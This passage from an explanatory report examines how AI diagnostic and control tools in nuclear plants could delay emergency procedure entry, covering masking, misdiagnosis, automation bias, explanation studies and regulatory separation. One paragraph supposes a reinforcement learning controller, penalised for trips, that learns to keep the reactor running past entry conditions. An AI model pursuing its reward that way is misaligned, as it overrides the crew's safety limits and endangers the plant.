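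Engineers at the consulting firm Mott MacDonald used STPA to study handover in designs where a person either shares control with an AI or supervises it (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025, *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*). The person is supposed to take over at a "fallback trigger", such as an exceeded safety margin, a fault in the automation or a plant state outside the design's limits.

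The automation could misread a trigger, stop monitoring before the operator has finished taking over, or request a takeover too late or not at all. The operator might keep watching a trigger instead of acting on it, take over without understanding the state of the plant, or hand control back while a trigger is still present. Causes of these failures include gaps in the AI's training data, too much or too little trust in the AI, and displays that hide what the operator needs to see.

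The analysis doesn't cover a particular plant or estimate how often any of this would happen. Its handover triggers also differ from EOP entry conditions, so if designers left an entry condition off the list of triggers, the automation could follow every handover rule and the crew could still enter the EOPs late. Mascherona and colleagues suggest automated reactor startup, the job KAERI's system does, as the next case to study.

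This section traces a late entry from start to finish, which neither analysis does. The mechanisms below are based on both analyses and on older work about automation.

### Masking

Masking occurs when automatic control compensates for a fault and so hides or delays its symptoms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the change in a reading, so that operators see no trend until the fault is beyond control.

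In this example with invented numbers, a coolant loop can lose 3,000 gallons between the normal pressurizer level and the level at which the crew must trip the reactor. A leak of 150 gallons a minute lowers the level to that point in 20 minutes. If a controller adds 100 gallons of makeup water a minute, the net loss is 50 gallons a minute and the same fall takes 60 minutes.

time to trip cue = 3,000 ÷ (leak rate − added makeup)

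The time the level takes to reach the cue rises steeply as makeup approaches the leak rate. With 140 gallons a minute of makeup it takes 300 minutes, and with 150 the level never reaches the cue.

The controller has postponed the cue by 40 minutes, but not all of that delay should be attributed to an AI tool. If the plant's ordinary level controller would have added 60 gallons a minute anyway, the cue would have come after about 33 minutes, and the AI would account for about 27 of the 40 minutes of delay.

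An operator could still see that the charging flow stays 100 gallons a minute above the letdown flow. The tank that supplies the charging pumps would also need refilling unusually often, and water might collect in the containment sumps. The AOP for a coolant leak would expose the discrepancy quickly, but only if something prompts the crew to open it.

Makeup water also protects the core. After 20 minutes, the loop with makeup has lost 1,000 gallons instead of 3,000. Even when the cue comes at 60 minutes, the loop holds as much water as it would have held at 20 minutes without makeup. Nobody should switch off the makeup to make a leak more visible, and raising charging is a step in the AOP.

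Makeup gives the crew more time, but the crew can use that time only if it knows about the leak. By 60 minutes, 9,000 gallons have leaked out instead of 3,000, and the plant has used 6,000 gallons of its makeup supply. If the leak is in a steam generator tube, all that radioactive water has gone into the steam side of the plant. The controller may also have no capacity left. If the leak then grew to 400 gallons a minute, the level would fall at 300 gallons a minute, after an hour in which the crew had seen little wrong.

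Some kinds of compensation don't protect the core. VTT summarizes a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) of the valve that isolates a steam generator in a pressurized water reactor. One reason an operator might fail to close the valve after a tube rupture is that a non-safety controller has switched on the pressurizer heaters to offset falling pressure. The heaters restore the pressure reading without replacing any of the lost water, and the higher pressure pushes more coolant out through the broken tube.

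That controller and the systems Bainbridge wrote about were ordinary automation. Masking can even happen without a controller. In VTT's account, a feedwater fault during a tube rupture could keep the steam generator level practically stable. AI might add coordination between controls. A learned controller that adjusts charging, letdown and heaters together could hold several readings steady for longer, in combinations that crews have not learned to recognize. Bainbridge proposed that automatic systems should also monitor for unusual movements in variables, and that they should fail obviously. For a leak, that would mean an alarm on the amount of makeup as well as on the level.

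### An emergency sorted into a known abnormal state

A classifier trained on nine abnormal states will assign any pattern to one of them unless its designers let it label a pattern as unknown. Suppose a steam generator tube breaks, an accident the training data did not include. Early on, the charging flow rises and the pressurizer level falls, much as they would with a leak in the letdown line. The display shows a letdown leak with high confidence. The crew opens the matching abnormal operating procedure and starts closing letdown valves. While they are still working through steps for the wrong fault, the level falls past the point at which they should have tripped the reactor.

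The operator can still look for a reading that doesn't fit the diagnosis. A letdown leak does not make the steam radioactive, so a radiation alarm on the steam side should be enough to reject that diagnosis. Another clue is an AOP step that has no effect, such as when isolating letdown does not slow the fall in level.

KAERI's 98.4 percent accuracy applies to the states the network learned. Working out the risk from such a figure takes a separate calculation, which can't cover an accident outside those states.

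The same mistake could disable the mode limit. If the automation uses its own classification to decide whether the plant is in an emergency, it could label a tube rupture as an abnormal state and continue. This seems the most natural reading of the "incorrect decision" that concerned Bae and colleagues.

Newer tools may not be limited to a fixed set of fault categories. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that helps operators with various tasks in a reactor simulator. A language model can describe a fault outside any predefined list, but its diagnosis can also be plausible and wrong.

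### Filtered alarms and silence

A tool that groups alarms or hides the less important ones can hide an entry condition. Such tools are attractive because a serious fault can set off dozens of alarms within minutes. In a boiling water reactor, for example, the drywell coolers might fail, causing drywell temperature and pressure to rise. The filter correctly treats high drywell pressure as a consequence of the failed coolers and moves that alarm to a secondary list, and the crew works on the coolers. But high drywell pressure is an entry condition whatever its cause, so the crew is delaying entry while it works on them.

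Silence can also postpone entry when a crew expects the tool to warn it. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms, but someone must still notice when the alarm system stops working. A quiet screen may mean that the plant is healthy or that the software has stopped. VTT lists a frozen screen among the reasons an operator might be unaware of a fault.

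The original gauge and alarm window would still show the high pressure if the designers kept them outside the filter. Crews can recognize a frozen display by a clock or trend line that has stopped moving. Experiments on reliance can measure how readily crews check other instruments when the tool is silent.

### A late request for takeover

An automatic controller needs a rule for when to alert the operator. A designer may well choose the point where the controller can no longer compensate, such as when a valve is fully open or a pump has reached its maximum flow. That point need not coincide with the entry conditions for an emergency procedure.

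In the leak example, the controller might run its makeup at full capacity and request a takeover only when the level reached the trip cue at 60 minutes. The crew would take over when it should already be tripping the reactor, and would still have to find out what the controller had been doing, whether the low level was real and which procedure applied. Bainbridge observes that operators who control a process by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its condition. An operator who takes over without warning has to make decisions with very little information. If the crew spends eight minutes catching up before it opens E-0, those minutes count as delayed entry even by the strictest definition.

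Before the request, a valve creeping toward fully open or a pump staying near its maximum shows that the controller is nearing the limit of what it can correct. The operator needs to see the valve position or pump output and know its limit. A display that shows only the controlled reading and its target would look normal until the controller could no longer compensate.

### Commands that continue after takeover

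The automation can also stay partly active after the crew takes control. A software fault might leave one control loop running, or the operator might switch a single valve to manual without realizing that the controller can produce the same effect through another.

Suppose the operator takes over charging during a leak to test whether a modest increase in flow will hold the level. The operator doesn't know that the automation is still gradually closing the letdown valve, which also helps hold the level. The level steadies, and the operator concludes that the leak is small enough for the AOP. When the valve is fully closed, the level starts to fall again, and the crew has lost the time it spent relying on the test result.

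The sign that automation could be postponing entry is equipment that moves without an operator's command, or a valve that is not in the position the operator selected. In the design VTT describes, a priority module resolves conflicting commands to the steam isolation valve by putting the protection system first, the operator second and the non-safety controller third. This does not stop a controller from acting on other equipment.

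Incomplete transfers of control happen with conventional equipment. Mascherona and colleagues cite a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One, where an incomplete switch of control-rod operation from automatic to manual led to excessive power within about 40 seconds. The event involved neither AI nor a late emergency procedure, but it shows how little time operators may have to notice an incomplete transfer.

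### A sensor fault that automation and crew share

KAERI's AI agent takes its readings from the plant's information system. If the crew's main displays use the same system, an error in it affects both the AI and the crew. For example, a pressurizer level transmitter might drift upward and read normal while the loop is losing water. The controller then adds no makeup water, the classifier reports nothing abnormal, and the operator's screen shows a normal level. An operator who uses the AI as a second opinion is still relying on the same faulty transmitter.

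An accurate reading can also mislead both the AI and the operators. At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level really was high, and an AI trained to use that level to measure coolant in the loop could have wrongly concluded, as the operators did, that the loop had enough.

Operators can check readings that don't come through the AI, such as the protection system's separate channels, falling coolant pressure, or radiation and water in the containment building. Bainbridge cites a 1977 suggestion that plants wire the displays for the main process readings directly and use software displays for finer detail. The directly wired displays would still give a crew something to compare with the AI's assessment of the plant.

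### A design goal of avoiding trips

An automated system may also postpone a trip by design. *Development of Operator Thinking Model and Its Application to Nuclear Reactor Plant*, which Miki, Endou and Himeno presented at a 1991 conference, describes an early example. The researchers gave operators faults to handle in the training simulator for JOYO, Japan's first experimental fast breeder reactor, and recorded what the operators said and did. One test simulated a sodium coolant leak with failed leak sensors. The researchers used these sessions to build a model of how operators think, then used the model to build an expert system to replace the operator's actions in an emergency. The system was meant to prevent a trip and keep the plant safe.

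The software scored each of the plant's operating goals, such as removing heat, by how far the relevant quantity had moved from normal toward its trip limits. If a score was poor, it estimated the urgency from factors such as the size of the deviation and how fast it was changing. It then searched for a combination of corrective actions that would keep the predicted readings within limits, trying another if one failed. A separate module determined when to trip the reactor if an emergency grew too quickly for the software to find a suitable action.

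Under this arrangement, a slow fault could lead to a long series of corrections. Each correction would move the reading away from the trip limit, the fault would bring it back, and the search would start again. The predictions add another risk because they assumed that each action would have the effect it has in a normal plant at full power. A plant with a leak or a failed pump may respond differently. Miki and colleagues report that the trial system could choose its actions in real time, but they did not measure whether it postponed trips that the plant needed.

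An operator could recognize this pattern from repeated corrections that grow larger or are followed by quicker returns toward the same limit. A log of the automation's actions, displayed where the crew can see it, would make the pattern clear.

Avoiding unnecessary trips is sensible because a trip stresses equipment, gives the crew new tasks and costs money. Human operators also want to avoid trips, and VTT lists reluctance to shut down and pressure not to trip among the reasons an operator might act too late. Similarly, a reinforcement learning controller that is penalized for every trip, but not for running past an entry condition, would learn to keep the reactor running as long as it could.

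## How operators respond to wrong or silent AI advice

In most of the scenarios above, an operator who checked another instrument would have seen that something was wrong. The delay in entry caused by a faulty AI tool therefore depends a good deal on whether operators check, and people tend to check less when a tool has usually been right.

### Automation bias, complacency and situation awareness

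Automation bias means following automated advice, or trusting the lack of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. Operators make an error of omission when they fail to act because the tool gave no warning, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation that other readings contradict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, cites evidence of both errors from aviation and monitoring tasks, where the automation contained no AI.

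Complacency is a decline in monitoring when automation performs reliably. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a related effect, learned carelessness, in which users of a reliable tool come to accept its output with little scrutiny. A tool that is right 95 percent of the time may do the most harm after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the important readings, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) lists late diagnosis and choosing the wrong procedure among the common results of losing situation awareness.

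These problems lengthen different parts of the time to entry. The crew in the earlier time-margin example needed 3 minutes to notice the reading and 5 to decide to enter the emergency procedure. If the crew relies on an AI tool to flag the reading and the tool stays silent, noticing might take 10 minutes. If the tool shows the wrong diagnosis, the crew might still notice the reading in 3 minutes but take 12 to decide, because it first works through the wrong abnormal operating procedure (AOP). Either error would use up 7 of the crew's 10 minutes of margin. Complacency makes the crew more likely to notice the reading late. Poor situation awareness can slow both noticing and deciding, especially after a handover.

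Operators probably find it harder to recover when the AI gives no advice than when it gives wrong advice. They can test a wrong diagnosis, as with the letdown valves, but when the panel is blank, they have no sign that the AI has missed something until someone reads the gauge.

### Experiments in nuclear simulators

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, asked 20 students, most of them in nuclear engineering, to handle a simulated steam generator tube rupture with three versions of the emergency procedures. The first was on paper, the second showed the same pages on a screen with links between them, and the third, the most automated, also displayed the readings and equipment that each step required. After three hours of training and some practice runs, every student used all three versions in random order. Once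 in each run, the experimenter froze the screens for three minutes and asked questions to test the student's situation awareness.

The students performed best with the most automated version, scoring 21.9 points higher than with paper, and rated their workload lower. But their accuracy on the situation awareness questions was about 17 percentage points lower. It dropped about 19 points for perceiving readings and 18 for predicting what would happen next, but did not change significantly for understanding.

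Qing and colleagues suggest that the students relaxed, and that they watched the procedure screen at the expense of the other three. The workload ratings fit the second suggestion better than the first. Of the six kinds of workload the students rated, only physical demand differed significantly between versions, so they seem to have searched and clicked less without thinking less. An AI panel that gathers the relevant readings in one place could also narrow operators' attention, and an entry condition might then appear on a screen that nobody is watching.

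The experiment used correct procedures and started after the accident had begun, so it did not test bad advice or how long operators take to enter the procedures. The students also worked alone. In a University of Idaho dissertation, Ulrich found that students and licensed operators performed similarly on a simplified nuclear simulator, but the operators had better situation awareness. The loss Qing and colleagues measured may therefore be smaller among professionals. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* reports much the same trade-off for an AI adviser in a simulated industrial control room. Operators performed better with less mental effort, but their situation awareness was at risk of falling as they came to depend on the adviser.

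Some researchers doubt that real control rooms show the trade-off predicted by the lumberjack model, a common theory that more automation helps in routine work but makes performance worse when the automation fails. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of this prediction with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models had been of little use in predicting performance. That is a good reason not to apply numbers from student experiments directly to a plant, but it doesn't show whether a licensed crew would catch a wrong diagnosis.

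Diagnostic tools change how operators search. In spring 1991, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, tested a Japanese expert system called DISKET on a full-scope simulator of a pressurized water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that operators diagnosed faults better with DISKET but searched directly and narrowly, while operators without it looked much more widely. Lee and Seong (2009), in *Experimental Investigation into the Effects of Decision Support Systems on Operator Performance*, also found that operators made fewer errors with nuclear support systems, most visibly in complex situations. A narrow search is efficient when the tool is right, but it makes operators less likely to come across a reading that contradicts the tool when it is wrong.

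In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Sandia National Laboratories researchers Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) studied what happens when a cyberattack makes displays wrong. A panel that reads normal during an accident puts a crew in much the same position as a silent AI tool does. Two licensed operators worked as a crew in a simulator at Idaho National Laboratory and faced two kinds of coolant leak, one of them through a stuck-open relief valve, as at Three Mile Island. They handled each leak once with true readings and twice with some readings falsely normal. The core had enough cooling every time, and the operators' ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly.

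The plant's automatic systems deserve some of the credit. Adams (2019), in slides also titled *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, notes that they intervened before the operators in some runs. Eye tracking showed the operators looking near the false displays, and they remarked afterwards that some of the indications seemed wrong, but neither fact establishes how quickly they stopped trusting the displays. The trial used a single two-person crew, which always saw the true readings before the false ones. The researchers did not report when the crew entered the emergency procedures, so although the trial shows that false readings need not lead to disaster, it does not rule out that they cause delay.

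*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) examines how crews hold on to a first diagnosis. It re-analyses recordings of five licensed crews at Halden, who had no AI tool. In one scenario, a small leak began in a steam generator 12 minutes after the start. A tube in another generator began to fail at 20 minutes and had broken completely by 40 minutes. The break masked the leak, and its radiation could plausibly account for the readings at the first generator.

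Three of the five crews acted as if only one steam generator were leaking at a time. Some changed their minds about which one was leaking without considering that both might be. Two crews sent for samples from the other generator and never followed up. A third crew recognized both leaks, but only after an experimenter playing a field operator called with the results. The highest-scoring crew allowed for more than one leak from the start and talked about the "ruptured steam generator or generators".

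These crews had formed the first diagnosis themselves. An AI tool could supply one within seconds, along with a confidence figure, and a crew might well hold on to that diagnosis as firmly as to its own. The evidence is limited because only five crews took part, they worked on a simulator of a plant that was not their own, and one expert scored them all. Andersen and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

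### Wrong advice in medicine and aviation

It is hard to find published trials that give licensed nuclear crews a wrong AI diagnosis and measure how long they take to enter the emergency operating procedures (EOPs). Medicine has far more evidence on wrong advice. In one recent medical experiment, participants had to decide from a set of readings whether an emergency was developing, much as control room crews do.

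Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment that Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten patients from their vital signs, laboratory results and other data, and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. The data stayed visible throughout, and depending on the case, participants had no AI help, a predicted chance of an emergency, notes pointing out the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 percent, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100 percent. A drop that large was possible because performance was calculated from the concern ratings, not as a share of right answers.

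Experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the other forty were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Share rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Share rated correctly when it was wrong |
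|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Bad advice can also do more harm than good advice does good. Stein cites a randomized study in which accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Such a tool may still help overall if it is right far more often than wrong, but an average can hide a group of cases in which users would have done better alone.

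Aviation provides an example closer to the control room. Stein describes simulator research in which pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so when one appeared. Interviews with operators are therefore a poor way to find out whether they would cross-check an AI tool.

The percentages from these fields should not go into a nuclear risk calculation. The clinicians mostly worked alone on separate cases, without a written limit that required them to act. A nuclear crew has several people, a changing plant and numerical entry conditions, all of which should help it catch an error. On the other hand, the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw a wrong suggestion in almost a third of the later cases, so they had many chances to become suspicious. A plant tool might make its first serious mistake after years of good advice. *International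 AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The direction of the effect probably does transfer, which means that even experienced operators can follow wrong advice while the contrary evidence is in front of them.

People can also trust a tool too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten of them, but it also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts and users whose trust collapsed after they saw the AI make a mistake. For EOP entry, distrust is usually less harmful than over-reliance. A crew that ignores a correct warning enters the EOPs about as late as it would have without the tool, unless it has cut back its own monitoring because the tool was there.

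### Whether explanations help

One proposed remedy is to show operators the reasons for an AI diagnosis. Shin and Lee argue in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* that operators need enough information to judge independently when the model is wrong, because they make the final decision. KAERI's use of SHAP has a similar purpose. Bae and colleagues want their classifier's reasoning to be open to checking, "like a white box".

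SHAP starts from the model's average output over a set of reference cases. It then divides the difference between that average and the current output among the inputs:

current output = average output + sum of the inputs' contributions

In an invented example, a steam generator tube breaks, and a classifier with no tube ruptures in its training data wrongly reports a letdown leak with 96 percent confidence. The classifier's average output for "letdown leak" is 11 percent. High charging flow adds 55 percentage points, the falling level in the tank that supplies the charging pumps adds 25, and all other readings together add 5. This explanation of the wrong diagnosis accurately describes how the model reached its output, and it looks convincing because both of the leading readings really are abnormal.

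The missing readings could also mislead the crew. Steam-side radiation might contribute almost nothing to the classifier's output because it never helped the classifier tell its training cases apart. An operator could mistake that low contribution for a normal radiation reading.

The reading that matters most for EOP entry can rank near the bottom of the list for a similar reason. If pressurizer level falls in several of the nine states, it does little to distinguish them, so its contribution could be near zero when it passes the limit for a reactor trip.

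SHAP is better suited to developers than to control room crews. Bae and colleagues expect it to reveal potential defects in their automation. An engineer who finds that a classifier doesn't use steam radiation can add tube ruptures to the training data before anyone installs the classifier. During a leak, a crew instead has a few minutes to determine whether the plant has met an entry condition.

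In trials, people shown explanations have still been misled by wrong AI advice. In the Ohio State experiment, the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and notes on the relevant data had very little influence on participants, even when the notes did not support the prediction. In the randomized study that Stein cites, biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy from its unaided level by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw a heatmap of the image along with the AI's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students).

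Confidence figures did no better in a ship-steering task. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 56 psychology students avoid collisions using an aid that sometimes recommended the wrong turn. Half also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, which was lower on the harder problems, where the aid made more mistakes. These students followed 60.6 percent of the wrong recommendations, while the others followed 51.3 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the figures helped students reject wrong recommendations.

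An explanation in advance worked better. In another experiment, with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues first explained which factors the aid used, including the rules for passing other ships. Students followed 72 percent of its correct turn recommendations, up from 66 percent in an earlier study, and 68 percent of its wrong ones, down from 85 percent. The aid had also changed between the two studies, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

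The wider research on transparency, meaning how well people can see what automation is doing and why, is more favourable. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency improved accuracy greatly and speed moderately, including when the automation failed. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, though letting them choose how much information to see brought no further gain.

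The most relevant evidence comes from three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in full-scope simulators, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). In two, the displays showed what individual controllers, interlocks and protective functions were doing, and the crews performed better. In the third, the automation carried out procedures itself and reported its activity on dedicated displays, and the benefit disappeared. An AI system that works through a startup procedure is more like the automation in the third experiment than in the other two.

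A later report, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), reviewed tests of a leading US military framework for showing people what an automated agent is doing. Task performance only sometimes improved as predicted, and the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Hiding the automation isn't a safe alternative. The report discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers deliberately made an automatic flight-control function invisible to pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed.

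These results are easier to reconcile if transparency mainly helps people check facts. An operator can check a valve position or interlock status against the rest of the panel. A confidence figure or a list of contributing variables describes the model, so it is much harder to check against the plant. This is an inference from rather different experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it directly with nuclear crews.

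On that view, the best part of Cho and Lee's proposed display is its comparison of current readings with entry conditions. This comparison stays on screen, while the alternative diagnoses and the reasons for them appear on request. However, the display makes the comparison for the AOPs that match its candidate diagnoses. If it wrongly diagnosed a letdown leak, the crew would see readings that fit the AOP for that leak. A list of EOP entry conditions shown beside the live readings, regardless of the diagnosis, would address delayed EOP entry more directly.

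### Procedures, colleagues and training

Nuclear crews have protections that radiologists and psychology students lack. Their emergency procedures start from symptoms, several people watch the same plant, and they train regularly in simulators. If these protections work well enough, wrong AI advice would waste a little time but rarely make a crew act too late.

The case for the procedures is strong because a crew that follows them before diagnosing the fault can keep the core cool even with a completely wrong idea of the accident. The two operators in the Idaho trial told Adams and colleagues that their job was to follow procedures and that they generally did not diagnose a fault until the plant was stable. They spent the first day of the experiment trying to work out what was wrong, then went back to following the steps.

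But the crew gets this protection only after it enters the emergency procedures. Until then it is choosing between AOPs, many of which are for particular faults, so a wrong diagnosis can lead it to the wrong one. The entry condition also affects how easily bad advice can mislead the crew. An AI tool can hardly convince a crew that a drywell pressure of 2.5 pounds per square inch is below a limit of 1.69. But a confident diagnosis of a minor leak could easily sway the crew's judgement of whether the pressurizer level is still falling despite extra water.

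Procedures can also discourage crews from looking further. In the Halden scenario with two leaking steam generators, Andersen and colleagues found that all five crews first tried to get local samples, but four gave up once they had entered the emergency procedures. In a second scenario, with coolant leaking into an auxiliary building, several crews did not look for the leak because the procedures did not require it. The crews that did look were no slower in completing the required steps. A crew in the wrong AOP may likewise follow its steps carefully without asking whether the procedure still fits the plant's condition.

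Colleagues catch some errors, but this helps only if the crew acts on what they say. In the lowest-scoring Halden crew, the reactor operator and the shift technical advisor several times suggested testing the other steam generator. The supervisor disagreed, and the crew soon dropped the idea. In these scenarios, larger crews did no better than smaller ones, and crews with a shift technical advisor did no better than crews without one. Stein cites an experiment in which teams responded no more successfully than individuals to problems that automation had failed to flag. A cross-check is most useful when the second person uses different evidence. If the supervisor and the advisor both read the same AI panel, their agreement adds very little evidence that they are right.

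Qing and colleagues, drawing on a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, write that instructions and training cannot prevent automation bias. Stein reports that training does reduce the bias, though it does not eliminate it, and that the reduction is greater when trainees experience deliberate automation failures than when they only hear that failures are possible. People who feel personally accountable for the outcome also make fewer errors of omission and commission, but merely complying with a procedure does not have the same effect.

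During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. According to Stein, a later analysis blamed both unwarranted trust in the classification and training that had put too little emphasis on verifying it independently.

Nuclear operators are well placed to do better because they already rehearse equipment failures in simulators. Instructors could add a tube rupture that the AI tool misidentifies as a letdown leak, or an entry condition that it never flags, and time how long the crew takes to open the EOP. Crews could also practise the habits of the best Halden crew, which held frequent status meetings and kept several explanations under discussion. But simulator sessions are occasional. Between them, the tool in the real control room may be right on every shift, and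 learned carelessness develops under those conditions.

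## What separation from the safety systems does and does not guarantee

Training and colleagues catch some of an AI tool's mistakes, but developers rest their safety case mainly on separation, which means keeping the AI apart from the equipment that protects the plant. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI is a non-safety system, so nobody relies on it to protect the plant in an accident.
2. It is independent of the safety systems physically, electrically, functionally and in its data links.
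3. It therefore cannot stop the safety systems from working, even if it fails.
4. It therefore cannot endanger the plant.

Bae and colleagues follow the first three steps for KAERI's system, but not the fourth. They write that its hardware and software should not affect how well the existing safety systems work, and that developers must verify all four kinds of independence to justify this. They call for a check on delayed entry just after listing the independence requirements, so they evidently did not expect independence to rule out delays.

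### What makes a system "non-safety"

American rules classify a system by what the plant relies on it to do. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) currently defines a safety system as one that must keep working during and after the accidents the plant is designed to withstand, so that the coolant boundary stays intact, the reactor shuts down and stays safely shut down, or any release of radioactivity stays within limits. The reactor protection system is a safety system, but the ordinary controllers for pressurizer level and pressure generally are not.

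"Non-safety" therefore means that engineers do not count on the system in their accident analysis, not that it could cause little trouble. The label also exempts a system from most of IEEE 603, the main American design standard for safety systems. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), only the standard's independence requirements apply directly to non-safety systems, though reviewers may use the rest as a starting point if a non-safety system is very important to safety. A developer can thus satisfy the standard by showing that the AI is well separated from the safety systems, without showing that its diagnoses are right.

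The international standard IEC 61226 sorts functions more finely, into categories A, B and C by their importance to safety. If crews consult an AI adviser before a trip, a regulator using the standard might put the adviser in one of the lower categories, which would bring some requirements for quality and testing.

### The four kinds of independence

Physical independence means that the AI's computers and cables are in their own cabinets and cable trays, separated from the safety equipment by distance or fire barriers. A fire in an AI server should then not reach the wiring that trips the reactor.

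Electrical independence depends on isolation devices. An optical isolator, for example, turns a sensor's electrical signal into light and back, so the reading can cross a gap that blocks current. This keeps a short circuit or voltage surge on the AI's side from reaching the safety system.

An electrically safe link could still carry a harmful message, so the data links need their own protection. One solution is a one-way hardware link, often called a data diode. The safety side has only a transmitter and the other side has only a receiver, so the AI can read the protection system's measurements but cannot send anything back. The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) accepts one-way hardware as a way to keep unauthorized users out of safety systems. NRC staff warn in the same draft that hazards from data links can be hard to find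 in complex systems.

Functional independence means that the safety system does not depend on the AI and that the AI cannot override it. The draft guide calls for all processing between a safety sensor and the equipment it activates to be independent of outside systems. If the AI crashes or produces nonsense, the trip calculation continues unchanged.

Some valves and pumps take commands from both the control system and the protection system, so they need priority logic. If the protection system signals a valve to close while the AI is holding it open, a priority module like the one VTT describes for the steam isolation valve blocks the AI's command. "Seal-in" circuits then keep the protective action going until it is complete, so the AI cannot reopen the valve halfway through. NRC guidance calls the priority logic command prioritization, and in 2023 the NRC incorporated that guidance into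 its regulatory guide on digital devices in safety systems.

These features all block direct paths from the AI to the safety equipment, but what the AI displays can still influence an operator's use of the trip switch.

### What the rules require

The main U.S. rule is General Design Criterion 24, in the NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. The plant must still have a protection system that meets all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence if any single part of a control system fails, or if a single part shared by the control and protection systems fails or is out of service. Criterion 24 therefore permits some sharing, but designers must limit connections between the two systems "so as to assure that safety is not significantly impaired".

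Other criteria require the protection system to start the safety equipment automatically when it detects an accident, and to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power. The system must also protect the fuel against any single malfunction in the systems that control the chain reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. An AI withdrawing rods by mistake would be such a malfunction. But an AI that also controlled the boron concentration could make errors with both at once, and an analysis of single malfunctions might not cover that combination.

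American law requires applications for new plants since May 1999 to meet the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. In December 2025, the NRC proposed adding the 2018 edition. When NRC reviewers apply the standard, they assume that non-safety equipment either fails or works, whichever would hurt the safety system. They also assume one random failure inside the safety system, which must still protect the plant.

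This assumption is the best support for the developers' third step because it does not depend on the AI performing well. If reviewers assume the worst about a neural network's effect on the safety system, they do not have to estimate how often the network is wrong.

The rules also protect the operators' ability to act. Under the NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft that the NRC (2010) issued in final form, the control room needs manual controls for starting every automatic protective action. These controls should take few steps to use and share as little equipment as possible with the automatic system. If the protection system is digital, the manual controls should connect downstream of its outputs, so that a software failure cannot block them.

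The draft comes closest to covering the crew's judgement in its provisions for protective actions that have no automatic version. The displays that operators need for these actions must be part of the safety systems, visible from the controls and hard to misread. Operators normally have 30 minutes to analyse the situation and respond, unless the designers justify a different figure. But these provisions do not prevent a non-safety AI screen from being placed next to the safety-grade display and contradicting it. If a wrong diagnosis on that screen takes up 12 of the 30 minutes, the crew has 18 left, even though every switch and gauge is working.

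Other countries follow similar principles. The NRC lists two international documents, the separation standard IEC 60709 and a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, as generally consistent with American standards, though it does not endorse either. KAERI's four kinds of independence (physical, electrical, functional and data communication) match those in the NRC's draft. In 2019, the NRC certified the Korean APR1400 design for use in the United States after reviewing it against American criteria.

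### What independence secures

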